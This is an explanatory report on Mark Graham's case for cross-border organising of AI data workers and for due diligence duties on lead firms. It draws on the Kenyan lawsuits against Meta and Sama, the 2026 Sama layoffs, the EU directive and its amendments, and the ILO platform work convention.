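# Mark Graham's proposals for organising data workers and regulating AI supply chains

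## Who Mark Graham is and the argument behind his proposals

Mark Graham is Professor of Internet Geography at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. He studies the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, most of whom are low-paid and work in poorer countries. He argues that these workers will get decent conditions only if they organise across borders and the companies that buy their work are held responsible for how suppliers treat workers.

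Graham has studied outsourced digital work in East Africa since undersea fibre-optic cables first connected Kenya to the rest of the world, more than 15 years ago. His team studied the region's outsourcing companies from 2010 to 2014, then spent six years on remote-work platforms in eight African and Asian countries. In 2018 he founded Fairwork, a research project that scores companies' working conditions out of 10. *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* (Graham, 2024) reports that Fairwork had scored almost 700 companies in 38 countries by July 2024. His University of Oxford staff page, *Professor Mark Graham*, also lists advisory work for the British government, the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

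His best-known statement of the case is *Feeding the Machine*, a book he wrote with James Muldoon and Callum Cant, which Canongate published in July 2024. Most chapters open with one person whose work goes into AI, such as a Kenyan content moderator, a technician at an Icelandic data centre or an Irish voice artist. The book calls AI an "extraction machine" that runs on other people's labour and creative work, while the profits go to a few large companies.

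### Data work and the contract chain

Data work is the human labour of labelling, checking and rating data for AI systems and of moderating online content. A data worker might mark the traffic lights in thousands of street photographs so that a driverless car can learn to recognise them, or compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024), which Graham co-wrote, does not count social media moderators as data workers if their decisions never feed into an AI system. Fairwork does count them, and so does Graham when he argues for reform.

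A lead firm, such as Meta or OpenAI, is the company that commissions the work and uses the result. It usually contracts with a supplier, which finds the workers. Many suppliers are business process outsourcing (BPO) companies, which employ office staff to do work for other companies. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, retells an example from the book. Meta hires BPO companies to take down posts that break Facebook's rules. These companies compete for the contract on price, and one of them employs Mercy, a moderator in Kenya who watches 500 to 1,000 videos a day, including some of suicides and torture.

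Other data workers are freelancers who pick up small tasks on online platforms. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* notes that they earn nothing for time spent searching for tasks, whereas BPO employers assign tasks to their staff and often pay them by the hour. Data work also happens in rich countries. The CWA, an American union, quotes a member who rates Google's search results as an employee of the supplier Telus.

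Supply chains can be longer than Meta's, and workers can lose part of their pay to deductions along the way. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025), a study Graham co-led, examined the work of Humans in the Loop, a small Bulgarian supplier whose clients include HP and Oracle. The company contracts some annotators directly and passes other projects to charities and small firms in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, and these organisations assign the work to freelancers. In 2024 its policy set a minimum of €4 an hour. One subcontracted worker told the researchers that fees took about a quarter of that, and the company's own audit found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40% to bank charges, currency conversion and tax. Humans in the Loop has since raised the minimum to €5 and capped its partners' deductions at 10%.

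For the same study, the researchers tried to map the BPO end of the industry. They searched business databases and LinkedIn, found more than 750 candidates, checked them by hand and kept 116 companies that appeared to sell human data work. Of these, 94% deliver at least some of that work from the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and 80% deliver it only from there, but 55% have their head offices in the Global North. India is the most common delivery location, used by 46% of the companies that listed locations, followed by the Philippines at 19%.

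These are percentages of companies, so a firm of fifty people counts as much as one of fifty thousand. The list leaves out freelance platforms and probably misses small local suppliers. For companies that also sell other services, such as accounting, the researchers couldn't tell which work happened where. They found that suppliers treat much of the information about their lead firms as confidential, which matters to anyone who wants to hold those firms responsible. A newer map, by the undergraduate Cunyan Ma, links technology companies to intermediaries and workers. In Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), Ma says that most knowledge of data workers still comes from anecdotal reports.

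### The argument, premise by premise

Graham has made the case in a book and several interviews. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. AI companies depend on a large amount of human data work.
2. They can move most of that work between countries cheaply.
3. A government or workforce that pushes up costs on its own therefore risks losing the jobs.
4. The lead firm, which chooses the supplier and sets the terms, has the power to improve conditions along the whole chain.
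5. So pressure has to come from workers in several countries acting together, and from rules that bind the buyers.

In *Q&A*, a 2025 interview with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, Graham said that data work makes up about 80% of the human labour in AI. He named no source there, but the typology paper gives the same figure and credits it to Cognilytica, an analyst firm that estimated in 2019 how time on AI projects is divided. KDnuggets' *High-Quality AI And Machine Learning Data Labeling At Scale* (2019) reports the estimate as "as much as 80%" of project time, spent on tasks that include cleaning and augmenting data as well as labelling it.

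That is a weaker claim than Graham's. The figure is closer to a maximum than an average, predates ChatGPT by three years, and seems to include hours that a company's own data scientists spend tidying files, so it can't show how much of the labour behind a current chatbot comes from Nairobi or Manila. But the argument requires only that lead firms cannot yet do without data workers, which their spending suggests. Market estimates cited by Alyanak and colleagues put data collection and labelling at $2.22 billion in 2022 and $3.77 billion in 2024.

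Graham argues that lead firms hardly care where most data work is done, because the tasks are standardised and sent over the internet. He calls the result a planetary labour market. Venezuela is an example. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada, a Yale sociologist, says that researchers in the late 2010s expected to find data workers in countries with strong outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. Web traffic showed a surprising number in Venezuela, where the economy was collapsing and platforms had found cheap, educated labour without building anything.

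BPO work is probably harder to move than that. Muldoon and colleagues point out that BPO companies charge more than platforms because they offer better quality, tighter information security and managers a client can talk to. Of the BPO companies on Fairwork's map whose working arrangements the researchers could establish, most have people working on site at least part of the time. A lead firm that drops one supplier has to find another with an office and trained staff, and for moderation in a regional language there may be few suppliers that can do it. Still, a contract can move to another country far more easily than a worker can, and none of the suppliers with head offices in the Global North advertised visa sponsorship.

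Graham says that if regulation raises costs in Kenya, the jobs can go to India, and if India also regulates, they can go to the Philippines. Politicians in each country therefore have a reason not to regulate bad jobs. Unions face the same threat, because a lead firm can decide that an organised workforce is too much trouble and move the work elsewhere. In these interviews Graham explains how regulation or organising can lead to job losses, but he doesn't count how often it does. The place to test this is Kenya, where data workers have formed unions and the supplier Sama has cut jobs.

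Graham bases his claim about lead firms on the clothing industry, where campaigners against sweatshops spent years persuading the public that Nike is responsible for factories it doesn't own. He thinks the same can happen to technology companies, though he admits that those campaigns did not get rid of sweatshops. A supplier or country that raised wages alone would be undercut, while a lead firm can write better pay into every contract it signs. A lead firm can replace Kenyan workers with Indian ones, but it has no substitute for European customers. This is why Graham emphasises the EU's due diligence directive, which applies to companies through the market they sell into.

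Graham's argument has a gap, because a lead firm that has to pay more everywhere can no longer avoid the higher cost by relocating, but it can still buy less labour.

### Will the workforce last?

A campaign for annotators in Nairobi would be defending disappearing jobs if AI models label their own data, or if lead firms come to want doctors and programmers more than people who draw boxes round traffic lights in images. Higher labour costs might even make those jobs disappear faster.

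Muldoon and colleagues cite the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli for the view that this labour is a structural part of making AI and unlikely to be automated soon. Tubaro and Casilli were writing in 2019 and 2020, which is old for this field. Of the 116 companies on Fairwork's more recent map, 57 date from the 2010s and 29 from the 2020s so far, and in 2025 Alyanak and colleagues expected the growth to continue. But the number of companies and the size of the market don't show how many people do the work. Spending can rise while the number of annotators falls, if more of the money goes to specialists.

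There are signs of a move in that direction. Humans in the Loop now pays extra for expertise on medical projects, and in November 2026 Hendrix summarised Posada's view that gig-style terms are spreading "even to doctors and lawyers". Though thin and without figures, this evidence suggests that AI companies still need people and that a professional qualification doesn't guarantee protection against insecure work. But an annotator in Gulu, the kind of worker Graham has most in mind, can't easily become a radiologist. If demand moves towards experts, her threat to stop working carries less weight, even if she has allies in Manila.

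### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Part of the industry presents data work as a way out of poverty. Leila Janah, the founder of Sama, promoted the slogan "give work, not aid". On Fairwork's map, 19 companies describe themselves as ethical or "impact" outsourcers that hire refugees or other disadvantaged people. On this view, campaigns that raise the price of such work hurt the people they are meant to help.

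The wages are low. Publishers Weekly's review of *Feeding the Machine* mentions a Ugandan annotator who earns the equivalent of $1.16 an hour. WageIndicator reports that platform workers often make less than the minimum wage and that BPO pay is often below the poverty line. These figures don't answer the objection, because a job that pays below the poverty line may still be better than farm work or no work. Settling the question would require comparing data workers with similar people in the same towns who didn't get the job, such as applicants whom a supplier turned away at random.

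Graham accepts much of the point. "The only thing worse than bad jobs is no jobs," he told Context, and elsewhere he quotes the economist Joan Robinson making a similar point. He wants to keep the jobs and improve them. Humans in the Loop shows that a supplier can do this, since its €5 minimum is above the living wage (the pay a person needs for a basic but decent life) in every country where it operates. But it has only about 125 active workers in a typical quarter, so it is weak evidence of what would happen at the scale of Meta's contracts. The better these jobs are compared with the alternatives, the more a worker loses when one disappears. That strengthens Graham's warning against acting alone, but it also means that getting the buyers' rules wrong would do more harm.

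### What the book proposes

The book's final chapter, "Rewiring the machine", sets out five strategies. Seaton (2026), in *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant*, a review for a Christian journal, lists them in this order:

1. Workers use their collective power across countries and across levels of the industry.
2. Consumers put pressure on companies.
3. Governments regulate and reach global agreements.
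4. Workers run more of the industry themselves.
5. Capitalism itself takes on a different shape.

The proposals range from things people are already attempting to things that would need a different economy. Graham's work through Fairwork is closer to the first kind. He plans to persuade lead firms to write Fairwork's standards into their supplier contracts, which is a more modest aim than worker ownership and doesn't depend on it.

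Reviewers mostly liked the book but said less about the proposals. DeNoma (2024), in the review *Feeding the Machine*, called it "essential and riveting" and welcomed its attention to cross-border workers' movements. Seaton found the suggestions well thought out but called the transformation they require "an enormous undertaking", and added that Christian readers will think lasting justice depends on God. Ethics Unwrapped praised the book's detail but expected many readers to see it as "a bit of an overwrought attack on the excesses of capitalism". None of the three asked what the reforms would cost, or whether lead firms would buy less data work once they had to pay more for it.

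## Organising data workers in Kenya and across borders

Graham wants data workers to form unions at the suppliers that employ them and to link those unions with workers in other countries who serve the same lead firm. These workers, he told Context, are "in effect, working for the same company". He sees the cross-border links as a defence against relocation. He called building them the challenge for the coming years, but did not say in that interview how workers would do it.

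Kenya has the longest record for testing Graham's proposals on organising data workers. Workers there began organising in 2019, five years before *Feeding the Machine* came out, and the organising was done by them and their lawyers rather than by Graham.

### Unions, associations and alliances

A trade union in Kenya must register with the state and then win recognition from an employer before it can bargain. The Labour Relations Act of 2007 requires an employer to recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the staff eligible to join. An employer doesn't have to negotiate a collective agreement on pay and conditions with a union it hasn't recognised.

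An association does not need to sign up a majority of workers at any workplace. It can admit freelancers and people between jobs, advise them and campaign for them, but no employer has to negotiate with it. An international alliance usually consists of unions, not individual workers. It can agree on common demands, but its ability to threaten a strike depends on what its member unions can do in their own countries.

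Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 1,100 members in 2026. It has a model contract, which shows workers what to ask for, and a voluntary code for companies, but employers can ignore both. An association still suits people who spend years in the trade without staying at one firm, because they can keep their membership when they change firms or lose a contract. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes one such worker, Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, mainly for BPO companies.

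### From one dismissal to a mass lawsuit

In 2019 Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to his legal filings, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama advertised such jobs under titles like "call centre agents" and didn't warn applicants about disturbing content. He tried to form a union, and Sama fired him soon afterwards. The company says he had bullied and coerced colleagues, and it also accused him of action that would put its relationship with Meta at "great risk". Sama was thus treating a dispute with its own staff as a threat to its contract with a client, which is the pressure Graham describes.

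Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. He wants compensation, an independent human rights audit of Sama's office, protection for union rights, and the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's employees. Sama denies the allegations, and Meta says it never employed him. His lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent because Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. If the court agrees, a lead firm could be liable under Kenyan law for conditions at a supplier, even without a European directive.

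The second case began with the dismissals of January 2023, when Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre. About 184 moderators sued in March (counts range from 183 to 187). They say the companies used redundancy to punish them for organising and speaking up. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the claimants, says it soon emerged that Meta meant to keep the Nairobi hub and switch it to another supplier, Majorel. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, none of the former Sama moderators who applied to Majorel got an interview. The claimants allege that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

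This complicates the argument about relocation because, according to Foxglove, the contract moved to a rival in the same city, so Meta didn't need cheaper labour abroad to replace the workforce. The moderators' knowledge of African languages didn't protect them either, although Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that Sama had supplied most of Facebook's moderation for the continent. For these workers, links with workers at other suppliers in Nairobi may matter as much as links with workers in Manila.

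The moderators won early in court. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya issued an interim order, which keeps things as they are until a trial, and treated Meta as the "true employer". Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the judge relied partly on the moderators' use of Facebook's own software. According to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators*, the order blocked the loss of all 260 jobs at the hub. Ongaya also told Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care.

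Enforcing the order was harder. The two sides entered mediation in August under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies had been stalling. DW reported that the moderators had turned down an offer as too low, which is compatible with her account. In December another judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, found that Meta's failure to pay the moderators was not deliberate contempt of court.

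Meta then argued that a Kenyan court could not hear the cases because the company wasn't registered in the country. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected its appeals in both cases, and Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that a judge later refused to halt proceedings for a further appeal. These rulings let the claims go to trial but don't decide whether Meta or Sama broke the law.

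No verdict on that has been reported yet. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2026) says Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court adjourned without a new date, and the petitioners considered asking the Chief Justice to intervene. In April the court ordered witnesses for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination, including Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director. The claimants dispute her statement that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. The court also refused Sama's request to throw out Motaung's amended claim. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) said the parties were waiting for a hearing date, four years after Motaung first sued.

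The litigation has since grown to include a suit by 30 former Meta moderators, which also covers work on data from Meta's smart glasses (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

A lead firm that ends its contracts in Kenya may still be sued there. In Motaung's case, the court accepted that it could hear claims against Meta partly because the company sells advertising to Kenyans. The court's jurisdiction in a separate case, over hate speech in Ethiopia, has a narrower basis. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court relied on the moderation centre that was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. A lead firm that buys annotation in Nairobi but sells nothing there might be much harder to sue once it has left.

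### A union without a known employer to bargain with

On 1 May 2023 more than 150 moderators voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. They worked on contracts for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance. The established Communications Workers' Union of Kenya supported them. By September the organisers counted about 400 members, mostly Kenyans but also migrants from countries such as Nigeria and Ethiopia. Context's *Mental trauma* reported that the organisers were struggling with slow registration and workers' fear of losing their jobs, and that some members had joined in secret.

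Sama said it applauded the new union and would "happily engage" with such a group, but the offer came too late for the people it had dismissed because the company had already stopped moderating for Facebook.

The organisation's registration was still pending in September 2023. Later coverage calls it a union, and Richard Mathenge introduces himself as its administrator in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. But there is no report that it completed registration, won recognition from an employer or signed a collective agreement. It may have registered without press attention, but the press would very likely have reported a collective agreement with a Meta supplier.

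The majority rule helps explain why. The union's 400 members outnumbered the 260 moderators at Sama's hub, but they were spread over several employers, and some were former staff, who no longer count towards the majority. The union would have needed more than half of the eligible staff at each supplier, including Majorel. When a supplier loses a contract and dismisses everyone working on it, the organisers have to start again elsewhere, even if nobody meant to break the union.

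In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. COTU, the country's trade union federation, welcomed the ruling. It should help most where the client already has an agreement with its own staff, as a factory that hires cleaners through an agency might. Moderators in Nairobi work in a supplier's office for a client whose own employees are mostly in other countries, so there may be no agreement to cover them. They would still have to win one, perhaps through an established union that is already registered.

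### The loss of Sama's Meta contract in 2026

On 16 April 2026 Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract for data annotation. The Data Labelers Association has about that many members. The journalist Caleb Sama (2026) reports in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends* that most of those given notice worked directly on the Meta contract, and that the company expected to cut the jobs before the end of the month.

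The decision followed a privacy scandal. Two Swedish newspapers, working with Kenyan journalists, had found that Sama's annotators were reviewing footage recorded by wearers of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC* lists what the workers saw, including bathroom visits, bank card details and intimate moments. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology and human rights, raised the matter with the country's data protection regulator on 6 March. The redundancy notices went out six weeks later.

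None of the accounts of the layoffs says that Meta was punishing a union. The timing suggests that the scandal is a more likely explanation, though it can't prove a motive. In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of walking away from documented harm that it could have corrected. This is a fair criticism of how the contract ended, but it isn't evidence of why it ended.

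Meta's power to save the jobs matters more for Graham's proposal. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) says that Sama tried to persuade Meta to stay and failed. A recognised union at Sama might have won more notice or better severance pay, but it had no claim on Meta. Sama had also presented itself as an ethical employer that offered living wages and medical cover, but this reputation didn't keep Meta as a client. A supplier with many smaller clients would have dismissed fewer workers after losing one, but workers don't choose their employer's clients.

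Events in Barcelona support this reading. Telus, a Canadian supplier, cut 2,062 moderation jobs there in 2025, citing the end of its Meta contract. Spain's main established unions agreed a redundancy package with the company but didn't prevent the job losses. In September 2026 a smaller union, FIST, asked a court to cancel the dismissals, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST calls the dismissals retaliation, because more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. If the court agrees, Spanish law will have protected workers against the loss of a contract in a way that bargaining didn't. For now, the Barcelona case suggests that recognised unions can negotiate the terms on which people leave.

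### Solidarity across borders

In April 2025 UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi. The alliance includes unions from countries such as Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland and the Philippines. It has called for living wages, limits on exposure to traumatic material and mental health support that continues after a contract ends. Africa Tech Workers Rising campaigns to organise technology workers across the continent. Neither appears to have won an agreement with a lead firm.

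American groups have come a little closer. People who rate Google's search results for the supplier Appen campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and Appen raised their pay to about $14 an hour in January 2023. But Google signed no agreement with the raters.

Content moderators have also won commitments from Facebook in an American court. More than 10,000 of them were covered by a lawsuit that accused the company of failing to protect them from psychological injury, and in 2021 a judge in California signed off on a settlement worth $85 million. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to measures to make its suppliers' workplaces safer. So a lead firm can accept duties towards people it doesn't employ. The moderators got these commitments by suing in the company's home country, and the settlement didn't give them a union or a way to reopen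 the terms later.

If Meta had wanted to move the smart-glasses work to another country in April 2026, a cross-border union would have needed workers at the new supplier to learn that the footage was the same work the Nairobi staff had lost, and then refuse it. Those workers would have needed legal protection, and enough of their neighbours would have had to turn down the vacancies. Nobody has yet shown that data workers can coordinate such a refusal across borders.

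Data workers organising across borders first need to find out who their client is. The African Content Moderators Union worked with Personaldata.io, a Swiss non-profit, to trace the flow of data from 39 African countries to subcontractors, most of them in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and on to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya new report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive* describes the resulting maps, which let a worker in one country discover that someone in another has the same client. This is a useful start on what Graham proposes, and the union did not need a majority at any employer to do it.

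### Why joint action is hard

Secrecy slows organising at every stage. Suppliers commonly make data workers sign confidentiality agreements, and Muthoni says these cover the material in the new Kenyan suit. Workers who can't safely name the client or describe the task will struggle to compare conditions with colleagues abroad. Lawsuits can make some of this information public, as the order to cross-examine Meta's director may do, but only after years.

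Fear of unemployment hinders organisers more directly. "There are few jobs in Africa, and many are breadwinners," Mathenge told Context. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts the moderators' pay at about $414 a month. That is low pay for watching horrific material eight hours a day, but someone who supports a family and has no other offer can't easily risk losing it. Migrants risk even more. The 2023 dismissals left many of them without work permits and facing having to leave Kenya, where their case was being heard.

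Labour laws also differ between countries. The Kenyan majority rule doesn't apply in Spain, and many countries restrict strikes in support of workers at another employer. An alliance can agree on one list of demands, but each member union has to pursue it under its own country's laws and on its own timetable.

The hardest problem is that workers in one country may gain when those in another lose. If a contract moves from Nairobi to Manila, Filipino workers get new jobs, and solidarity would mean giving those up for strangers. An agreement on minimum pay would be a smaller sacrifice. Unions in both cities could refuse to support contracts that pay below a shared minimum, while leaving the lead firm free to choose between the cities. This wouldn't protect any particular job in Nairobi, but it would make undercutting less attractive. It would also require strong unions in both places, and building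 even one has proved difficult in Kenya.

Governments compete for the same contracts. *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes a petition by 35 workers asking a court to stop a business bill. The workers say that Kenya's president promised on 9 December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, that the majority leader confirmed technology companies had threatened to pull out unless the bill passed, and that the Senate gave the workers no chance to speak. This is the claimants' account, but it fits the pattern Graham predicts, and Gathimba argued in November 2026 that the government had in effect taken Meta's side. Kenya's judges have allowed the claims against Meta to continue, but on the workers' account its politicians have tried to prevent such claims in future.

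Kenyan campaigners still want action at home. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of the BPO industry. Tighter Kenyan rules would risk driving the work to other countries, which is why Graham puts more hope in European law.

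## Legal duties on the companies that buy data work, and their place in AI governance

Graham wants regulation on what he calls the demand side, where a law can bind the lead firm itself. He has in mind supply-chain due diligence laws, which require a company to find, prevent and remedy harm to people in its own operations and among its suppliers. France and Germany have such laws, and in 2024 the EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which member states must turn into national law.

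In 2025 Graham told Context that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive was the "last best hope" for enforcing decent standards in global supply chains. He did not expect the United States or China to act, and he thought no other country or bloc could create a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because they can't afford to lose the EU market. He was already less confident by then. Donald Trump was back in the White House, and Graham expected American technology companies to push back and didn't know how Europe would respond.

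The EU amended the directive in February 2026, before any company had to comply with it. Most of the duties remain, but they apply to fewer companies, start later and are harder to enforce in court.

### How the law would reach an annotator in Nairobi

An annotator in Nairobi who labels video for Meta might be employed by a local supplier that pays her less than a living wage, and her manager might have threatened to fire anyone who joins a union.

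The directive can help her only if it applies to Meta. As amended, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers a company from outside the EU if its net turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion two years in a row. Meta earns many times that from advertising in Europe. An EU company is covered only if it has more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover and more than 5,000 employees, so the French AI developer Mistral has too few employees to be covered, whatever its sales. The employee test applies only to EU companies, so an American developer with Mistral's headcount would be covered if it met the turnover test.

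Her employer doesn't have to meet any threshold, because it counts as part of Meta's "chain of activities", which includes suppliers whose work relates to the development of a product or service. Labelling data for an AI model fits that wording, and moderating Facebook posts probably does too, as part of providing the service. Indirect suppliers also count, so the directive would still cover her if she worked for a subcontractor. In the law review article *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, Johnston (2025) examines more than a dozen enacted and pending laws and notes that many focus on physical goods. The CSDDD explicitly covers services, which makes it better suited to data work.

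Some suppliers have duties of their own. Majorel, which took over Facebook moderation in Nairobi, has belonged since 2023 to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing group far above both thresholds.

Meta would then have to look for harm, starting with a broad survey of where in its chain harm is most likely and most severe. It would use only reasonably available information for this survey, then examine those areas in depth. Even at that stage, it could ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it had no other reasonable way to get it. A lead firm that preferred not to know about harm could use these limits as an excuse. It would struggle to do so in Nairobi, after years of litigation and press coverage, but annotators in cities that no journalist has visited would be less protected.

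The directive covers the harms in her case. Its list includes a living wage for employees, a living income for the self-employed, and the right to join a union without retaliation. Meta would have to take "appropriate measures" against these harms. It might draw up an action plan with deadlines, write the standards into the supplier's contract, and check that the supplier meets them. It might also have to change its own purchasing practices, which could mean paying the supplier more.

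She could complain to Meta directly, and so could her union or a campaign group acting for her. Meta would have to act on a well-founded complaint. This could help organisers in Kenya, because a union can complain even if the supplier doesn't recognise it. She could also take her evidence to the national regulator responsible for Meta, which can investigate, order changes and impose fines. The European Commission says the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is for the most serious violations.

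Meta must provide a remedy if it caused the harm, alone or jointly with the supplier, but it can choose whether to pay compensation if only the supplier caused it. Her lawyers would therefore argue that Meta paid the supplier too little for it to pay a living wage, much as the Kenyan claimants argue that Meta controlled their work.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The European Union made the amendments in *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as Omnibus I because it changes several laws at once.

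| | 2024 version | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Suppliers | Direct and indirect | Direct and indirect, with limits on requests for information |
| Right to sue | EU-wide rule | Left to national law |
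| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From 26 July 2029 |

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the new thresholds cut the directive's scope by 70%. The Centre cites SOMO, a Dutch research group, which counted 2,907 companies that the directive still covers. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have headquarters outside the EU. The cut affects data work less than its size suggests, because the largest buyers remain covered. A growing developer such as Mistral might have crossed the old thresholds by 2029, but is much less likely to cross the new ones.

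The Commission had also wanted to limit most in-depth checks to direct suppliers. The final text doesn't include that limit, although it lets a company start with direct suppliers where the risks are equal. The wider scope matters most to annotators at the far end of a chain of subcontractors.

The change to civil liability weakens the annotator's position most. The 2024 version would have required every member state to hold companies liable for harm they caused by intentionally or negligently failing in their duties to prevent or end it. Now each country decides whether such a failure is grounds for a claim. The EU also dropped a requirement that countries let unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf. It also removed a rule that courts apply the directive's liability provisions even when foreign law would otherwise govern the claim. Without that rule, European courts will usually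 apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, which here would be Kenya.

Member states can still provide all of this in their own laws. If a court holds a company liable, victims have a right to full compensation. They have at least five years to sue. They can also ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, which would help workers at suppliers that keep client contracts secret.

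The EU justified the amendments as a way to reduce the burden on business. American pressure may also have contributed, as Graham feared. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU promised Washington that it would propose changes to the liability rule, but the Commission had already proposed removing the rule that February.

Companies will first have to comply more than three years after Sama dismissed the annotators in April 2026, which is a long wait for this industry. By July 2031, the Commission must report on whether to restore the old thresholds and whether to cover more companies in high-risk sectors.

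### National laws and the platform work convention

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees in the country or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm, including at suppliers with which they have an established relationship, and victims can sue companies that fail to do so. Germany's 2021 law covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. A regulator can fine them, but the law creates no new right to sue, and companies have to examine indirect suppliers only when they have concrete signs of a problem. Neither law uses sales to decide which companies it covers, so an American AI developer with many European customers and few European staff can escape both, a gap the CSDDD would close.

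France and Germany may narrow their laws to match the directive, but they may not set different general rules on its core duties. Countries can still go further by regulating specific products, services or situations. A due diligence law for content moderation might qualify, but one for the whole AI sector probably wouldn't, because the preamble to the 2026 amendments rules out national due diligence rules for an entire sector.

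Another route is through the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards. On 12 June 2026 it adopted a convention on platform work, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026).

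The convention covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it protects the self-employed. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses, so a freelancer who labels images through a platform should benefit. One of the convention's articles lets workers withdraw from serious and imminent danger without undue consequences. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this should protect online workers from having to keep looking at harmful content.

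The convention may not cover an employee in a Nairobi BPO office. It defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work, and a BPO company where human supervisors hand out the tasks may not fit that definition. However, a BPO company that supplies workers to a platform counts as an intermediary.

A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Bot Populi reports that the US government voted against this one and the Indian government abstained. Because so many BPO companies deliver data work from India, India's position matters more to data workers than the size of the majority in favour.

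### Will lead firms improve conditions or avoid them?

Many buyers of data work are too small for the CSDDD to cover, and a supplier could keep its worst terms for workers on their projects. The directive could still protect many workers, because a few very large buyers support a lot of jobs, as the layoffs at Sama showed. But nobody has published the share of data work that the covered companies buy, and suppliers' secrecy makes it hard to estimate.

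A bigger worry is that companies will comply only on paper. The directive requires appropriate measures rather than a guaranteed result, so a company that searches properly but misses something faces no penalty. Companies must reassess their measures every five years, instead of yearly as in the 2024 version, or sooner if there are signs of new risks or a significant change. A labelling contract can begin and end between reassessments. Johnston concludes that AI companies aren't yet complying with the due diligence laws that already apply to them.

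A French case supports the same conclusion. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its vigilance plan, after a union sued over the treatment of subcontracted workers, but it declined to order the specific measures the union wanted. However, under the CSDDD, a company that hired outside verifiers can still be liable in national law. Certification could therefore help a lead firm prepare for the law without protecting it from claims.

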